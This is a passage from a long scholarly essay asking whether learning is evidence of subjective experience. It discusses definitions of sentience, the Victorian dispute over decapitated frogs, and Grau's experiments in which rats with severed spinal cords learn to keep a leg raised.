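# Is learning evidence of subjective experience? Robots, cultured neurons and severed spinal cords

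## The question and the shape of the argument

Subjective experience is private, so anyone who wants to know whether an animal, a machine or a piece of living tissue has it must rely on observable evidence. Learning is among the kinds of evidence people cite most often. An animal that learns to avoid whatever injures it seems to mind the injury. Scientists and philosophers of consciousness disagree about how much weight to give that impression, and much of their disagreement is about systems that learn but that hardly anyone believes feel anything.

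One such system is the lower half of a rat. Surgeons cut the rat's spinal cord at chest height, so that nothing below the cut can signal to the brain. The hind legs hang free, and an electrode shocks one of them whenever it straightens. Over half an hour, the leg stays bent for longer and longer at a time, and so receives less shock. In *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation*, Grau, Huie and colleagues (2012) compare this with a standing person who, after a few shocks, would hold the leg up, knowing that lowering it would bring another. In an intact rat, most observers would call the same change avoidance of pain. Yet Grau and colleagues hold that their rats perceive no pain from the shocks, because the fibres that would carry the signal to the brain have been cut.

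### Experience, sentience and nociception

A state is a subjective experience if there is something it is like, for the system itself, to be in it. The phrase comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked in 1974 what it is like to be a bat. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) gives the example of a child chasing a ball across a field. Physics can describe the path of both, but the chase feels like something only to the child. Much of what happens inside the child is also unfelt, such as the pituitary gland releasing its hormones or the tiny corrections of grip that keep a cup from slipping. So even in a creature that certainly has experiences, the nervous system makes useful adjustments that nobody feels.

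As Birch admits, "what it is like" is barely a definition. Fuller definitions tend to assume a theory, for instance that experiences have special non-physical properties, and then people who reject the theory can no longer use the word. "What it is like" at least lets people with different theories argue about the same thing.

"Sentience" causes more trouble because it has two accepted meanings. Browning and Birch (2022), in *Animal sentience*, distinguish a broad sense, the capacity for any subjective experience, from a narrow one, the capacity for experiences that feel bad or good, such as pain and pleasure. An animal could be sentient in only the broad sense. For example, an animal with a primitive nerve net might have an experience like the static on an untuned television, which felt neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Ethics and animal-welfare law mostly rely on the narrow sense, and the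 word is best kept for it, with "subjective experience" for the broader capacity.

A third usage is much weaker than the other two. The 2022 paper on DishBrain, a network of cultured neurons that improved at the video game Pong, defined sentience as "responsiveness to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes". Birch objects that the living cells of a brain-dead person would probably meet this definition. The definition also removes the question without answering it, because learning cannot be evidence for sentience if sentience simply is adaptive responsiveness.

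The difference between the broad and the narrow sense matters when interpreting the experiments. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* (Mason and Lavery, 2022), a review of the evidence on pain in fish, points out that the components of experience can occur separately in people. Someone born unable to feel pain can still see, hear and enjoy things. According to the review, a fish that recognises itself in a mirror may well be visually aware of its own body, but this tells us nothing about whether a hook hurts it. Nor does learning a task that uses only neutral lights and tones show whether an animal can feel pain, however well it performs.

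Nociception is the detection and processing of harmful stimuli. It can happen without any felt pain, as when someone unconsciously shifts in a chair to protect a joint. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" of the kind associated with actual or potential tissue damage, and adds that activity in sensory neurons alone is not enough to infer it. Pain can also occur without nociception. *Pain Perception and Modulation* (2025) gives the example of phantom limb pain, which people feel in a limb that is no longer there to send signals.

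### Why anyone takes learning as evidence

People stop doing what hurts and repeat what pleases them, and the feelings seem to cause the learning. Nobody can observe an animal's pain directly, so researchers extend this pattern to animals by inference to the best explanation. Birch argues that if an animal behaves in a way that a feeling such as pain would explain well, it usually has that feeling. Mason and Lavery, following the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and the philosopher Richard Brown, stress that explanations without feeling must also fail, and the severed spinal cord bears directly on this condition.

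Some theories give feeling a specific function in learning. An animal often has to choose between different kinds of goods, such as food and warmth, and needs some way to compare them. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* (Paul and colleagues, 2020) describes the proposal that conscious pleasure provides the common currency for these comparisons. *The value of consciousness* (2025) goes further and conjectures that rewards have to be felt before they can fully guide complex behaviour over time. It cites experiments by Skora and colleagues in which people needed awareness to learn from the consequences of their actions. Both ideas are plausible for people, but neither rules out that another mechanism does the same job in other systems.

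Some researchers tie feeling and learning even more closely by building the link into their definitions. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* (2025) defines an animal's affective states as the states that rewards and punishers produce, and a reward as anything the animal will work for. Reward learning then shows an affective state almost by definition, but leaves open whether the animal feels it. According to Browning and Birch, the biologist Marian Dawkins complains that her colleagues infer feelings from affective states without arguing for the inference. *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans* (2011) does argue for it. Electrical stimulation of emotional circuits deep in the brain works as reward or punishment in learning tasks, and the paper contends that if this cannot serve as a reasonable gold standard for animal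 feeling, no credible experimental approach is left. That may be true, but the lack of a better method would not make this one valid.

### The kinds of learning

"Learning" covers abilities of very different difficulty, and the case for experience depends on which one an author has in mind.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. The leaves of the mimosa plant fold when a drop of water hits them. After many drops they stop folding, but they still fold when a finger touches them. In Pavlovian conditioning, one stimulus comes to predict another. For example, a tone regularly precedes a shock, and the animal starts to react to the tone. Trace conditioning is Pavlovian conditioning in which the first stimulus ends before the second begins. For example, a tone sounds, and after a second of silence a puff of air hits the eye.

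Instrumental learning depends on what the animal does. For example, a rat presses a bar more often when pressing brings food. Operant learning in the strict sense also requires the animal to learn an arbitrary new action, one the trainer could have replaced with another or taught with a different reward. Goldfish that learn to bump a lever for food may qualify. Grau and colleagues say that the spinal rat does not. The shock already makes its leg bend by reflex, training only prolongs the bend, and nobody could use the same shock to teach the leg to straighten.

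Writers use the terms "instrumental learning" and "operant learning" inconsistently. Grau and colleagues treat operant learning as one kind of instrumental learning. Mason and Lavery treat the two as separate, and use "instrumental" only for changes in the form or timing of a response the animal already makes. Whether "instrumental learning needs awareness" is true can therefore depend on which definition is used.

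In *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function*, Grau, Hudson and colleagues (2024) use two criteria for learning. The effect of training must last, and it must show when trained and untrained animals are later tested under the same conditions. The change in the spinal cord meets both. Some theorists reply that "true" associative learning creates an entirely new link, while the cord only strengthens an existing tendency. Grau and colleagues answer that the textbook cases don't clearly meet this standard either, since even the tone in eyeblink experiments has some power to evoke a blink before training. This dispute hardly matters for the question of experience. If an ability comes in a form that requires no feeling, anyone who offers it as a sign of feeling has to say which form they observed.

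### The argument in steps

The argument that runs from the severed cord to a conclusion about fish, crabs or machines has four steps.

1. Someone proposes a response as a marker of experience, meaning an observable feature that raises the probability that a system has it.
2. A system that, as far as anyone can tell, feels nothing shows the response.
3. The response can therefore occur without experience.
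4. Taken alone, then, it is weak evidence that the next system to show it feels anything.

Trace conditioning has gone through all four steps. Clark and Squire found that people came to blink at the tone only if they could report that a puff of air would follow. *Fishnition* (2021) describes how other researchers then argued that honeybees and fruit flies are conscious, since they also learn when there is a gap between the stimuli. It counters that trace conditioning also works when experimenters hide the first stimulus from awareness, and in patients in a vegetative state.

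That last counterexample shows that the argument is vulnerable at step 2. Birch describes the case of Kate Bainbridge, who lay unresponsive for about five months with an inflamed brain. Her doctors presumed she was unconscious, but when she could communicate again, she described pain and terror during her treatment. A patient who shows no sign of awareness may still be aware, and the same doubt applies, less strongly, to every system in the argument.

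Three different conclusions are easy to confuse here. To say that a response is not sufficient for experience is to say that it can occur without experience, which is all that step 3 establishes. To say that it is not necessary is to say that experience can occur without the response, and Bainbridge is the proof of that for outward behaviour. So a creature that fails a learning test may still feel. The four steps give no support at all to the claim that fish, or anything else, feel nothing. (A feature can also be necessary without being sufficient. If pain requires nociceptors, then the sharks and rays that seem to lack them may be unable to feel it, while their presence in trout settles little.)

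"No evidence at all" is a stronger claim than either. How much a marker should change someone's confidence that a system has experience depends on how often systems with experience show the marker, divided by how often systems without experience do. If the figures were 90 per cent and 30 per cent, the ratio would be 3, and someone who began at even odds should move to three to one. The marker is no evidence only if the ratio is exactly 1. A single system without experience that shows the marker proves that the second figure is above zero, but not how large it is. If many different kinds of systems without experience show it, that is a reason to think the figure is high.

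This bears on a disagreement about whether many responses together are better evidence than one. Researchers who argue that fish feel pain often present a long list of responses, on the view that the set is persuasive even if no single item is. Mason and Lavery answer that responses as consistent with unawareness as with awareness have little or no value, however many there are. The arithmetic supports them if every ratio is 1, because the product is then also 1. But if each ratio is 1.5 and the responses are independent, three of them multiply to about 3.4. Browning and Birch accept that trace conditioning alone would not make a strong case for awareness in honeybees. They would take more interest in a large and varied cluster of abilities, provided each is one that awareness improves in people. That condition keeps the ratios above 1, and a list of reflexes would not meet it.

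### Mason and Lavery's screen

Mason and Lavery turned the argument into a procedure for a debate that had stalled. Of 43 published responses to an article by the neuroscientist Brian Key, who denies that fish feel pain, 83 per cent took no firm position. Mason and Lavery ask two questions about every proposed marker. Can subjects that we may reasonably take to be unconscious do this? And in people, does it always accompany a reported feeling, and if so, which one? They call a response that unconscious subjects can make a "red herring" and exclude it as evidence.

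They draw the unconscious subjects from four groups, abbreviated S.P.U.D.: spines, plants and protozoa, unaware humans, and decerebrate animals. They remark that a fish could pass every discredited test and be no more sentient than a potato. They also state the assumption on which each group rests.

| Group | What Mason and Lavery assume | The reservation they record |
|---|---|---|
| Plants and protozoa | Experience requires a nervous system | This is the conventional view, but some disagree |
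| Spinal cords cut off from the brain | In an animal that has a brain, experience requires the brain | Animals that never evolved a brain are a separate matter |
| Decerebrate mammals and birds, which have lost the forebrain | In mammals and birds, experience requires the cerebrum | Some researchers disagree; animals that never evolved a cerebrum are a separate matter |
| People who are asleep, anaesthetised or unaware of a stimulus | People who report no awareness have none | Faint awareness may linger, or people may forget it; a lapse in a conscious creature may be a poor guide to one that is never conscious |

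The third assumption already guides laboratory practice. Research guidelines generally treat decerebrate rodents as free of pain and do not require anaesthesia for further surgery on them. They do require it for an animal that has lost only its cortex and still has its thalamus, a relay deep in the forebrain.

Plants and protozoa are the simplest cases for the screen. *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, jerks backwards when given an electric shock, and after enough pairings of vibration and shock it jerks at the vibration alone. In one experiment, pea seedlings grew towards a breeze that had predicted light, though a later attempt failed to repeat the result. Mimosa leaves close less in response to a lit match after being sprayed with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Avoidance and a weaker reaction under a painkilling drug therefore fail the first question, and perhaps simple Pavlovian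 learning does too. All three have been used to argue that fish feel pain.

The *Paramecium* is excluded only because it lacks a nervous system. Browning and Birch ask why, if lacking a nervous system cancels the inference from behaviour to pain, lacking a neocortex, as fish also do, does not cancel it. No agreed theory of consciousness settles this question. The screen's starting points come from background belief, and Mason and Lavery concede that proving the absence of sentience is nearly as hard as proving its presence. They still think it highly defensible to treat what these subjects do as possible without feeling, especially when a response appears across the whole range of subjects. The abilities they have not convincingly found in these subjects include strict operant learning and certain uses of working memory.

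All four groups consist of living things that evolved. Applying the screen to robots and cultured neurons extends it beyond these groups, and each case needs its own assumption. With a simple robot, an engineer can read the program and see that a few lines of code produce the flinch, which makes it easy to believe that the robot feels nothing. Cultured neurons are harder for a sceptic to dismiss, since many are the same kind of cell that most researchers hold responsible for experience in humans.

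## The headless frog and the first dispute over the spinal cord

The severed spinal cord is the oldest of these test cases. In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published experiments on decapitated frogs and concluded that the spinal cord is conscious. Over the next 25 years, other physiologists repeated the experiments and came to agree on most of what the frogs did, but they still disagreed about whether the frogs felt anything.

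Pflüger was attacking the reflex theory of the English physiologist Marshall Hall. Hall held that a touch or a burn sends a signal along a nerve into the cord, and the cord sends another straight out to the muscles, without any feeling or act of will. Part of his evidence was that a frog without a brain wipes acid off its skin. Pflüger studied what such a frog does when it cannot wipe in its usual way.

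### Pflüger's experiment

*The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016) gives the procedure as later textbooks described it. The experimenter hangs the frog from a hook and touches its thigh with paper soaked in acetic acid. The frog wipes the spot with one foot. The experimenter rinses the acid off, waits five minutes, cuts off that foot, and applies the acid again. The frog then typically wipes with the other foot or rubs its thigh against a nearby surface.

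A mechanism with a single fixed output should keep waving the stump. Pflüger took the frog's change of method as a sign of consciousness, because the frog seemed to choose a new means to the same end. Since the brain was gone, he concluded that the spinal cord produces consciousness on its own. On this view, cutting an animal's cord can leave it with two minds. Huxley's 1870 paper *Has a Frog a Soul?* quotes Pflüger as saying this about a kitten. He claimed that the front half cries, runs and bites, while the back half "feels, wills, and moves just as voluntarily".

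At first it was unclear how much of the nervous system these frogs had lost. "Decapitated" could mean a cut at any of several heights, and early researchers often did not specify which. The frog's behavior depends on whether the cut is above or below the medulla oblongata, the lowest part of the brain, which joins the spinal cord. A frog cut above the medulla turns itself over when laid on its back, while one cut below it stays there and stops breathing. But William Rutherford reported in 1871 that a frog cut below the medulla still uses its other foot when it loses the one it prefers. So Pflüger's result did concern the cord, and experiments settled this part of the dispute fairly easily, as Klein points out.

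Another German physiologist, Friedrich Goltz, got more striking behaviour from frogs without brains. He stood an upside-down jar full of water in a larger vessel and pushed a frog up into it through the neck. Lewes reports in *The Physical Basis of Mind* (1877) that a blinded frog with its brain intact rose, bumped against the closed end, felt its way around until it found the neck, swam out and came up for air. A brainless frog did the same. This frog had presumably kept at least its medulla, since breathing depends on it, so the escape is better evidence about the lower brain than about the cord. Goltz thought such behaviour too adaptable to be a simple reflex and credited the nerve centres with a "power of adaptation", but he did not clearly side with Pflüger.

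### Lotze's reply and the heated water

The philosopher Hermann Lotze soon replied to Pflüger, suggesting that the frog's nervous system had learned these movements while the animal still had its head. What looks like choice would then be a complicated habit that the cord can carry out mechanically, with no experience to guide or accompany it.

But headless frogs also cope with situations they can hardly have met before. If the experimenter holds one leg out at a right angle to the body and puts acid on it, the frog slowly raises its other leg into the same position and wipes at the acid. Huxley, who rejected Pflüger's conclusion, agreed that a frog would never have faced this problem in ordinary life. A stock of rehearsed movements therefore can't explain the response, but a more general mechanism, inborn or learned, could bring a free foot to the irritated spot wherever the leg is. The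 response to a new situation shows that the mechanism is general, but is little evidence of whether the frog feels anything. Klein nonetheless found Lotze's refuted version repeated, without supporting evidence, in a Harvard physiology textbook of 1911.

Goltz also obtained a result that seems to count against the view that the spinal cord can feel. When he slowly heated a brainless frog in water, it sat still until the heat killed it, whereas an intact frog struggles to get out. Lewes replied that the brainless frog had lost only its sensitivity to temperature.

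The physiologist Michael Foster objected to this in a letter to *Nature*, *Effects of Temperature on Reflex Action* (1873). He pointed out that removing the brain cannot have destroyed the frog's sensibility, because a brainless frog with only its toes in the slowly heated water does pull its leg away. Lewes could reply that warming the whole body dulls the cord to heat, but then the frog's stillness would show what heat does to a cord and would be poor evidence about cords in general. The experiment is also hard to use against Pflüger, because anyone who denies that pulling the leg away shows feeling in the cord cannot then treat sitting still as proof that the cord feels nothing.

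### Lewes's defence of the cord

George Henry Lewes, an English critic and philosopher who also did physiological experiments, was Pflüger's most able ally. He accused the reflex theorists of arguing in a circle. They said that reflexes involve no sensation because they continue without the brain, and that only the brain has sensations because reflexes continue without it. Lewes compared them to a man who insists that gold comes only from Mexico and Peru. When shown a nugget from California, the man admits that it passes every test for gold, but he calls it "auruminium" because it was found somewhere else.

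In one experiment, Lewes cut a frog's spinal cord about halfway down the back and left the brain intact. When he irritated the front of the frog, it crawled off on its front legs, dragging its hind legs. When he put acid on the hind legs, they tried to crawl while the front legs lay still. Lewes interpreted this as each part of the cord having a will of its own. Most people would say that the hind legs had lost voluntary movement, since they do nothing while the front legs crawl, but he argued that by the same reasoning the front legs had lost it too.

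Lewes then argued more generally that, for any outward sign of sensation and will, a headless animal can be found that shows it. Either headless animals feel, or nobody has grounds for thinking that whole ones do. This reverses the argument from counterexamples. A reflex theorist assumes that the cord feels nothing and concludes that choosing a new foot is a poor marker of feeling, whereas Lewes assumes that it is a good marker and concludes that the cord feels. William James later remarked that one can "level up or level down" in this way for ever.

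But Lewes's claim about *any* sign was too strong. In 1858 he had named two signs, choice and spontaneity, which means acting from an inner impulse without an outside stimulus. Frogs without their cerebral hemispheres lack spontaneity. They jump and swim when prompted, but left alone they sit, and they starve unless someone puts food in their mouths. Lewes later dropped spontaneity from his list, arguing that every action has a stimulus, whether or not an observer can find it. A critic could still use spontaneity as a marker to tell whole frogs from headless ones.

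Lewes and his opponents may also not have been discussing the same thing. Lewes denies that the back half of a divided animal feels pain, pleasure, hope or terror, because he thinks these need combinations of nerve activity that only the front half can supply. He attributes "Sensibility" to the cord, but allows that much of this is unconscious even in healthy people. A Dutch contemporary, Schröder van der Kolk, called an unconscious sensation inconceivable. If Lewes's sensibility includes states that no one subjectively experiences, his opponents could have accepted much of what he said about the cord without granting it any subjective experience. Pflüger used the word "consciousness", but Klein finds him loose and poetic about what he meant by it.

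### The patient who feels nothing

The strongest argument against a conscious spinal cord came from patients with spinal injuries, who, unlike frogs, can say what they feel. A man whose cord is destroyed in the middle cannot move his legs at will and feels nothing in them, but his leg still pulls up violently when someone irritates the skin of his foot. Huxley reasoned that the lower part of the man's cord has no connection with his consciousness or will, and that it was safe to think the same of the frog unless contrary evidence turned up.

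The biologist T. H. Huxley's 1870 paper is mainly about whether a frog has a soul. Huxley imagines cutting a frog between the medulla and the rest of the brain and sending the two parts a hundred miles in opposite directions. Each part still acts purposefully. If the soul is in only one of them, then purposeful action needs no soul. If it is in both, it has either split or stretched over two hundred miles, and Huxley could not see how such a soul would differ from matter. He was more cautious at this stage about whether the frog is conscious, a separate question that he called "a totally insoluble problem".

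Four years later, in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), Huxley sounded much surer. He wrote that the frog that wipes with its other leg has "no consciousness" and is "a mere insensible machine". His one new piece of evidence was that pressure on the front part of the brain, or extensive damage to it, abolishes consciousness in people, whereas damage to the spinal cord, however high up, leaves it intact apart from the missing sensations. He inferred that human consciousness probably depends on the front of the brain alone, and that other vertebrates are probably like humans in this. The analogy is a reasonable argument that the frog probably lacks consciousness, but it doesn't justify the certainty with which he describes the frog.

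Lewes thought only the evidence from patients with spinal injuries kept people from accepting his view, and he gave them a chapter. He begins with a patient of a doctor named Hunter. When a prick made the man's leg kick, someone asked if he felt any pain. "No," he answered, "but you see my leg does." People repeated this as a joke, but Lewes thought it was literally true. In his view, the injury had divided the man's nervous system in two. The upper part included the mouth, so it could describe its own sensations, but nothing that happened in the legs reached it. The lower part had no way to describe anything. Lewes compares asking the man whether his leg hurts to asking someone who has lost an arm whether he feels the anatomist's knife in it. If the amputated arm pushed the knife away, Lewes says, he would have to admit that the arm felt, although the man did not.

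In September 1875, The Spectator described the idea that a spinal fracture leaves two sensitive creatures, one of them unable to think or speak, and called it a startling hypothesis that physiologists did not hold. Huxley had already conceded that no one would be forced by logic to give it up. He relied instead on the legal maxim that what does not appear should be treated like what does not exist. But the two sides disagreed about whether the cord's consciousness appears, since Pflüger and Lewes thought it did every time the frog changed feet.

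Lewes was right on the narrow point that the patient's report is good evidence about whatever is still connected to his mouth, but not direct evidence about the cord below the injury. Huxley's brain-damaged patients do not provide that evidence either, because someone whose brain has stopped working cannot report on the cord. Lewes added that an organ can be necessary for a function without being its only seat. For example, breathing stops when the medulla is destroyed, but nobody concludes that the medulla does the breathing by itself.

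He had another reply that gets less attention and may be better. The patient's leg jerks when someone pricks it, whereas the frog switches to a different foot. Even if the human cord feels nothing when it produces a jerk, we can't assume the same of a cord that produces much more flexible behavior.

Lewes's position leaves him with only behaviour as evidence. He has no report from the cord and no independent reason to trust the behavioural marker in a cord that has lost its brain. He comes close to admitting this when he discusses a dog with a divided cord, which tightens its rectum against a pencil but relaxes it for faeces. He offers this as evidence of discrimination, but grants that a cord without feeling might discriminate in the same way, and says that the case gains its force from the other grounds for thinking that the cord feels.

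The patients show that a leg can pull away from injury while the person it belongs to feels nothing. This is true whether the cord is a machine or has sensations of its own, so withdrawal alone is weak evidence of pain as the patient would have meant the word.

### How the dispute ended

Huxley answered Lewes's dilemma by accepting that purposeful behaviour is no proof of conscious control, even in a healthy human. On this view, consciousness accompanies the working of the body as a steam whistle accompanies a locomotive, without moving the wheels. He still believed that people and animals are conscious, but he could not use their behaviour as a sign that consciousness was guiding them.

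By the end of the century most physiologists had sided with him. According to Klein, this happened because research into mechanical reflexes was productive and researchers stopped asking whether the cord was conscious, not because of any experiment. Klein concludes that both sides relied on conventions about what counts as a mark of consciousness, and that no experiment could have forced either side to change. That seems right about the frog experiments, each of which fitted both views. Other evidence may be different, since an observation can make a view less probable without refuting it.

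Lewes also mentioned learning, although it played a small part in the dispute. He quoted the physiologist Freusberg, who found that after an animal's spinal cord was cut, its legs reacted more delicately with practice. The skill faded within days if the practice stopped, and Lewes answered that the brain forgets too. But the passage he quoted doesn't compare these animals with others that had rested for the same length of time, so some of the improvement may have been recovery from the operation.

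## Spinal cords that learn without a brain

Recovery, rather than learning, may explain Freusberg's results. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs to compare animals that have had the same surgery and stimulation and differ only in whether their movements have consequences. James Grau, a psychologist at Texas A&M University, and his group have made that comparison in rats since the 1990s.

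### Master and yoked rats

In these experiments, a surgeon cuts a rat's spinal cord at the second thoracic vertebra (T2), high in the chest. Once the rat has recovered, the experimenter tapes a wire to the paw of one hanging hind leg. When the leg straightens, the tip of the wire touches a salt solution and closes a circuit that shocks a muscle at the front of the shin. The shock makes the leg bend, which lifts the wire out of the solution and ends the shock, usually after about 80 milliseconds.

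Grau calls this rat the master. A second rat, the yoked one, has had the same surgery and gets a shock whenever the master does and for just as long, regardless of where its own leg is. A third group hangs in the apparatus and gets no shocks. Over 30 minutes the masters hold their legs up for longer and longer, and the yoked rats do not. The shock alone can't explain this difference, because both received the same amount, but only the masters' shocks depended on the position of their own legs.

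Learning theorists had already rejected this comparison. Earlier physiologists had also reported that master and yoked rats with severed cords behave differently, but Church and Lerner pointed out that a machine that cannot learn would produce a difference too. Such a machine could have two mechanical legs that rise when shocked and then sink at a speed that varies each time. If the master leg takes three seconds to reach the solution and the yoked leg takes two, the yoked leg sits in the solution for a second, until the master leg lands and both get a shock. If the yoked leg is slower, it is still in the air when the shock comes. Over many rounds, the yoked leg spends much more time in the solution than the master leg, although neither has learned anything.

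Grau and colleagues therefore measured the average length of each bend instead. For every minute of training they calculated:

response duration = (60 seconds − time in solution) / (number of bends + 1)

For example, a leg that touches the solution 29 times in a minute, for 80 milliseconds each time, scores about 1.9 seconds, while a leg that touches it five times scores about 9.9 seconds. The real masters' scores rose. A mechanical master leg's score would not rise, and it should if anything be lower than its yoked partner's, because the master would bend more often.

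The effect depends on the strength of the shock. Rats given a weak shock soon habituated to it, and masters given a very strong one behaved just like Church and Lerner's machine. So the group adjusts the current for each rat until they all bend their legs with the same force at the start.

### Testing for a lasting change in the cord

During training, the master and yoked rats differ in what is happening to them as well as in what they have learned. The researchers therefore gave a second test in which every rat received shocks that depended on its own leg. They first reset the force of the bend to reduce the influence of tired muscles and habituation. Rats that had never been shocked learned in the usual way, and former masters learned somewhat faster. Former yoked rats did not learn, even though they bent their legs more often than any other group and so were repeatedly exposed to the consequence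 of bending.

The common test shows that training has a lasting effect, but not where in the body that effect lies. A muscle that has contracted hundreds of times might simply have become stiffer. Crown, Ferguson and colleagues (2002) tested this in three experiments in *Instrumental learning within the spinal cord*. In the first they cut the sciatic nerve, which connects the leg to the cord, and in the second they anaesthetised the cord with lidocaine. The shock still made the leg bend, because the electrodes act on the muscle directly, but neither group of rats learned. Without a working cord, the leg behaved like the machine that Church and Lerner had imagined, and in some of these animals the length of the bends varied by less than 10 per cent from minute to minute.

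In the third experiment, the researchers trained one leg and tested the other, which learned faster than it would have if the first had not been trained. A change in the trained muscle could not have helped a leg on the other side of the body.

The group also tried a harder version of this test, in which the wire hung 8 millimetres into the solution instead of 4, so the leg had to rise further to end the shock. Untrained rats never mastered it, but rats trained at 4 millimetres did, with either leg. A greater capacity to learn seems to carry over to the other leg, since the rats still had to learn the new position.

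Further cuts and injections narrowed down where the learning happens. Rats still learned after the surgeon isolated a short stretch of the lower cord, between the fourth lumbar and third sacral levels, from the rest of the cord. So this form of learning needs only that stretch, the nerve and the leg.

### What the cord responds to

Grau's group shifted the timing of the shock to test which part of it teaches the rats to bend the leg. When the shock began and ended 100 milliseconds late, the rats did not learn. Delaying only the start also disrupted learning, but delaying only the end made no difference. Learning therefore depends on the leg's position when the shock begins, rather than on the relief an observer might assume the rat feels when it stops. Grau and colleagues conclude that "escape learning" is the wrong name for this, and they speculate that learning to escape may require a brain.

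The cord's ability to learn is also limited. It failed when the shock was delayed by a tenth of a second, whereas animals in trace conditioning can learn across a gap of a second. But this may not accurately measure how long the cord can retain a signal, because a delayed shock can come when the leg is lower and so train the wrong posture.

Grau and colleagues explain the learning as a kind of Pavlovian conditioning. Sensors in the leg constantly signal its position. A master rat's shocks always begin at the same leg angle, so that angle comes to predict the shock and to trigger some of the bending that the shock causes. As the leg sinks towards this angle, the muscle tightens and slows the fall. A yoked rat's shocks begin at many different angles, so none of them becomes a signal. On this account, the rat doesn't need to make the movement itself. Gravity pulls the leg down, and the group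 expects that training would work equally well if a therapist moved it.

The leg's resting angle varies a lot between rats, and the researchers could train a higher position too. So the apparatus can't be producing the result by holding every leg at one special angle at which shocks have a stronger effect. The cord must somehow register the angle at which the last shock came.

Grau and colleagues describe this as a way for the organism to "directly perceive" whether it has control. They take the idea from the psychologist James Gibson, who argued that the image on the retina already contains cues to depth, so the brain often needs no further calculation. "Perceive" here means only that the information is present in the incoming signals. It doesn't imply that the cord feels anything, or knows what will happen if the leg drops.

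### A memory in the muscle

In *Evidence That the Central Nervous System Can Induce a Modification* (2020), Hoy and colleagues trained rats, then anaesthetised the spinal cord or cut the sciatic nerve. Neither step affected the trained response, although either one prevents learning if done before training. The leg stayed up even when they removed the part of the cord that the learning requires. These findings showed that the group had been mostly wrong to assume, for years, that a trained leg stays up because the cord sends stronger commands to the muscle.

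The lasting change was at the junction where the nerve meets the muscle. Nerves make muscles contract by releasing acetylcholine, and training had enlarged the areas of muscle that carry receptors for it. The muscle also responded more strongly to a given signal. The researchers could also produce longer bends without input from the cord by stimulating the nerve and muscle together.

So when former masters relearned faster with the same leg, some of the advantage may have come from the muscle rather than from memory in the cord. But the muscle can't explain why the learning transferred to the other leg, or why rats learn nothing if the cord isn't working during training.

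This also bears on Lewes's suggestion that a severed cord might have feelings of its own. He could have applied it to the learning, which needs the cord. Afterwards, the raised leg looks to an observer as if it is still guarding against the next shock, but by then no part of the central nervous system is keeping it up. To attribute feeling there too, Lewes would have had to credit it to the place where a nerve joins a muscle.

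### What uncontrollable shock does

The yoked rats' failure in the common test surprised the researchers, who had expected them to learn as well as untreated rats. To study this failure, they wrote a program that delivers brief shocks at irregular intervals averaging two seconds. Six minutes of this, or about 180 shocks, prevents a spinal rat from learning for up to 48 hours. Shocks to the opposite leg or the tail have the same effect, so the problem isn't in the muscle being tested. If the researchers anaesthetise the cord before the shocks, the rat learns normally afterwards.

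Grau and colleagues compare this with learned helplessness. Intact animals that have received shocks they could not control often fail later to avoid shocks they can control. The cord resembles these animals in other ways. Training rats with controllable shock first protects them against harm from uncontrollable shock. Training can also reverse the harm if the rat gets naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors and temporarily restores the ability to learn. The benefit is still there the next day, after the drug has worn off.

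The group suggests that uncontrollable shock leaves the cord's pathways for harmful stimuli so excitable that they can no longer make the selective changes that learning requires. Injecting a paw with capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, inflames the skin and makes these pathways more excitable, and it also impairs learning. *The role of BDNF in spinal learning*, a thesis from Grau's laboratory, reports that the growth factor BDNF can substitute for the protective training. An animal's failure to learn after uncontrollable shock is therefore not enough to show that it has despaired, though these findings don't prove that helplessness in an intact animal is unfelt, since brains also depend on growth factors.

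The timing of the shocks also matters. Grau's group found that 180 shocks impair learning whether they come at regular or irregular intervals. With 900 shocks, the impairment persists if the intervals are irregular but disappears if they are regular. It still disappears if the experimenters omit half of the regular shocks at random, as long as the rest come at their scheduled times. The group thinks the rhythm engages the circuit that drives stepping, which lies slightly higher in the cord. When they cut the connection between this circuit and the part that learns, regular shocks did as much harm as irregular ones.

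It is doubtful how much of this happens in an intact rat. If the uncontrollable shocks come before the surgeon cuts the cord, they do not impair later learning, because fibres from the brain protect the cord. This protection fails if the rat is under anaesthetic. The cut itself also changes the cord. It weakens the inhibition that the transmitter GABA normally provides, and when Grau's group restored that inhibition with a drug, spinal rats could no longer learn to keep the leg up. So the experiments show that a cord without a brain can produce this kind of avoidance, but not that it does so in a healthy animal.

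### NMDA receptors

The learning depends on NMDA receptors, which also contribute to many forms of learning in the brain. An NMDA receptor responds fully only if it receives the transmitter glutamate while its cell is already strongly active. It therefore detects when two signals coincide, and it can start a process that strengthens the connection between them. Drugs that block these receptors prevent spinal rats from learning, and one of them, AP5, has a larger effect at higher doses.

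Too much stimulation of the receptors is also harmful. *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training* describes an experiment in which researchers injected NMDA, the chemical the receptor is named after, into the fluid around the cord. The more NMDA the rats received, the less well they learned when tested a day later. This fits the idea that uncontrollable shock uses up the cord's capacity for change.

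AP5 also abolishes the response in rats that have already learned it. Grau and colleagues treated this as a peculiarity of the cord, because NMDA receptors in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, are generally thought necessary for starting a change but not for maintaining it. But Hoy found that blocking NMDA receptors in the muscle also stops the trained response, so some of AP5's effect may have occurred outside the cord.

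The shared chemistry is a good reason to think the cord and the brain learn in related ways. It is weaker evidence about experience, because the same receptors have similar roles in the hippocampus, a severed cord and apparently a leg muscle.

### Pavlovian conditioning in the cord

The cord can also learn to associate one stimulus with another. The neurobiologist Richard Thompson and his students stimulated one nerve in the leg weakly and then another strongly enough to make the leg bend. After repeated pairings, the weak stimulus produced a stronger bend than it did in animals given the two stimuli separately. Later work showed that the weak stimulus has to come first, and that the response fades if the weak stimulus is repeated alone.

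In *Associative Learning and Memory for an Antinociceptive Response in the Spinalized Rat* (1990), Grau, Salinas and colleagues conditioned a different response, a reduced reaction to harmful stimuli. In a later version of the experiment, the group paired a mild stimulus to the leg with a strong shock to the tail 30 times. Afterwards the mild stimulus made the rats slower to flick their tails away from heat. Although the rats had no connection between the tail and the brain, they looked as if they were bracing for the shock.

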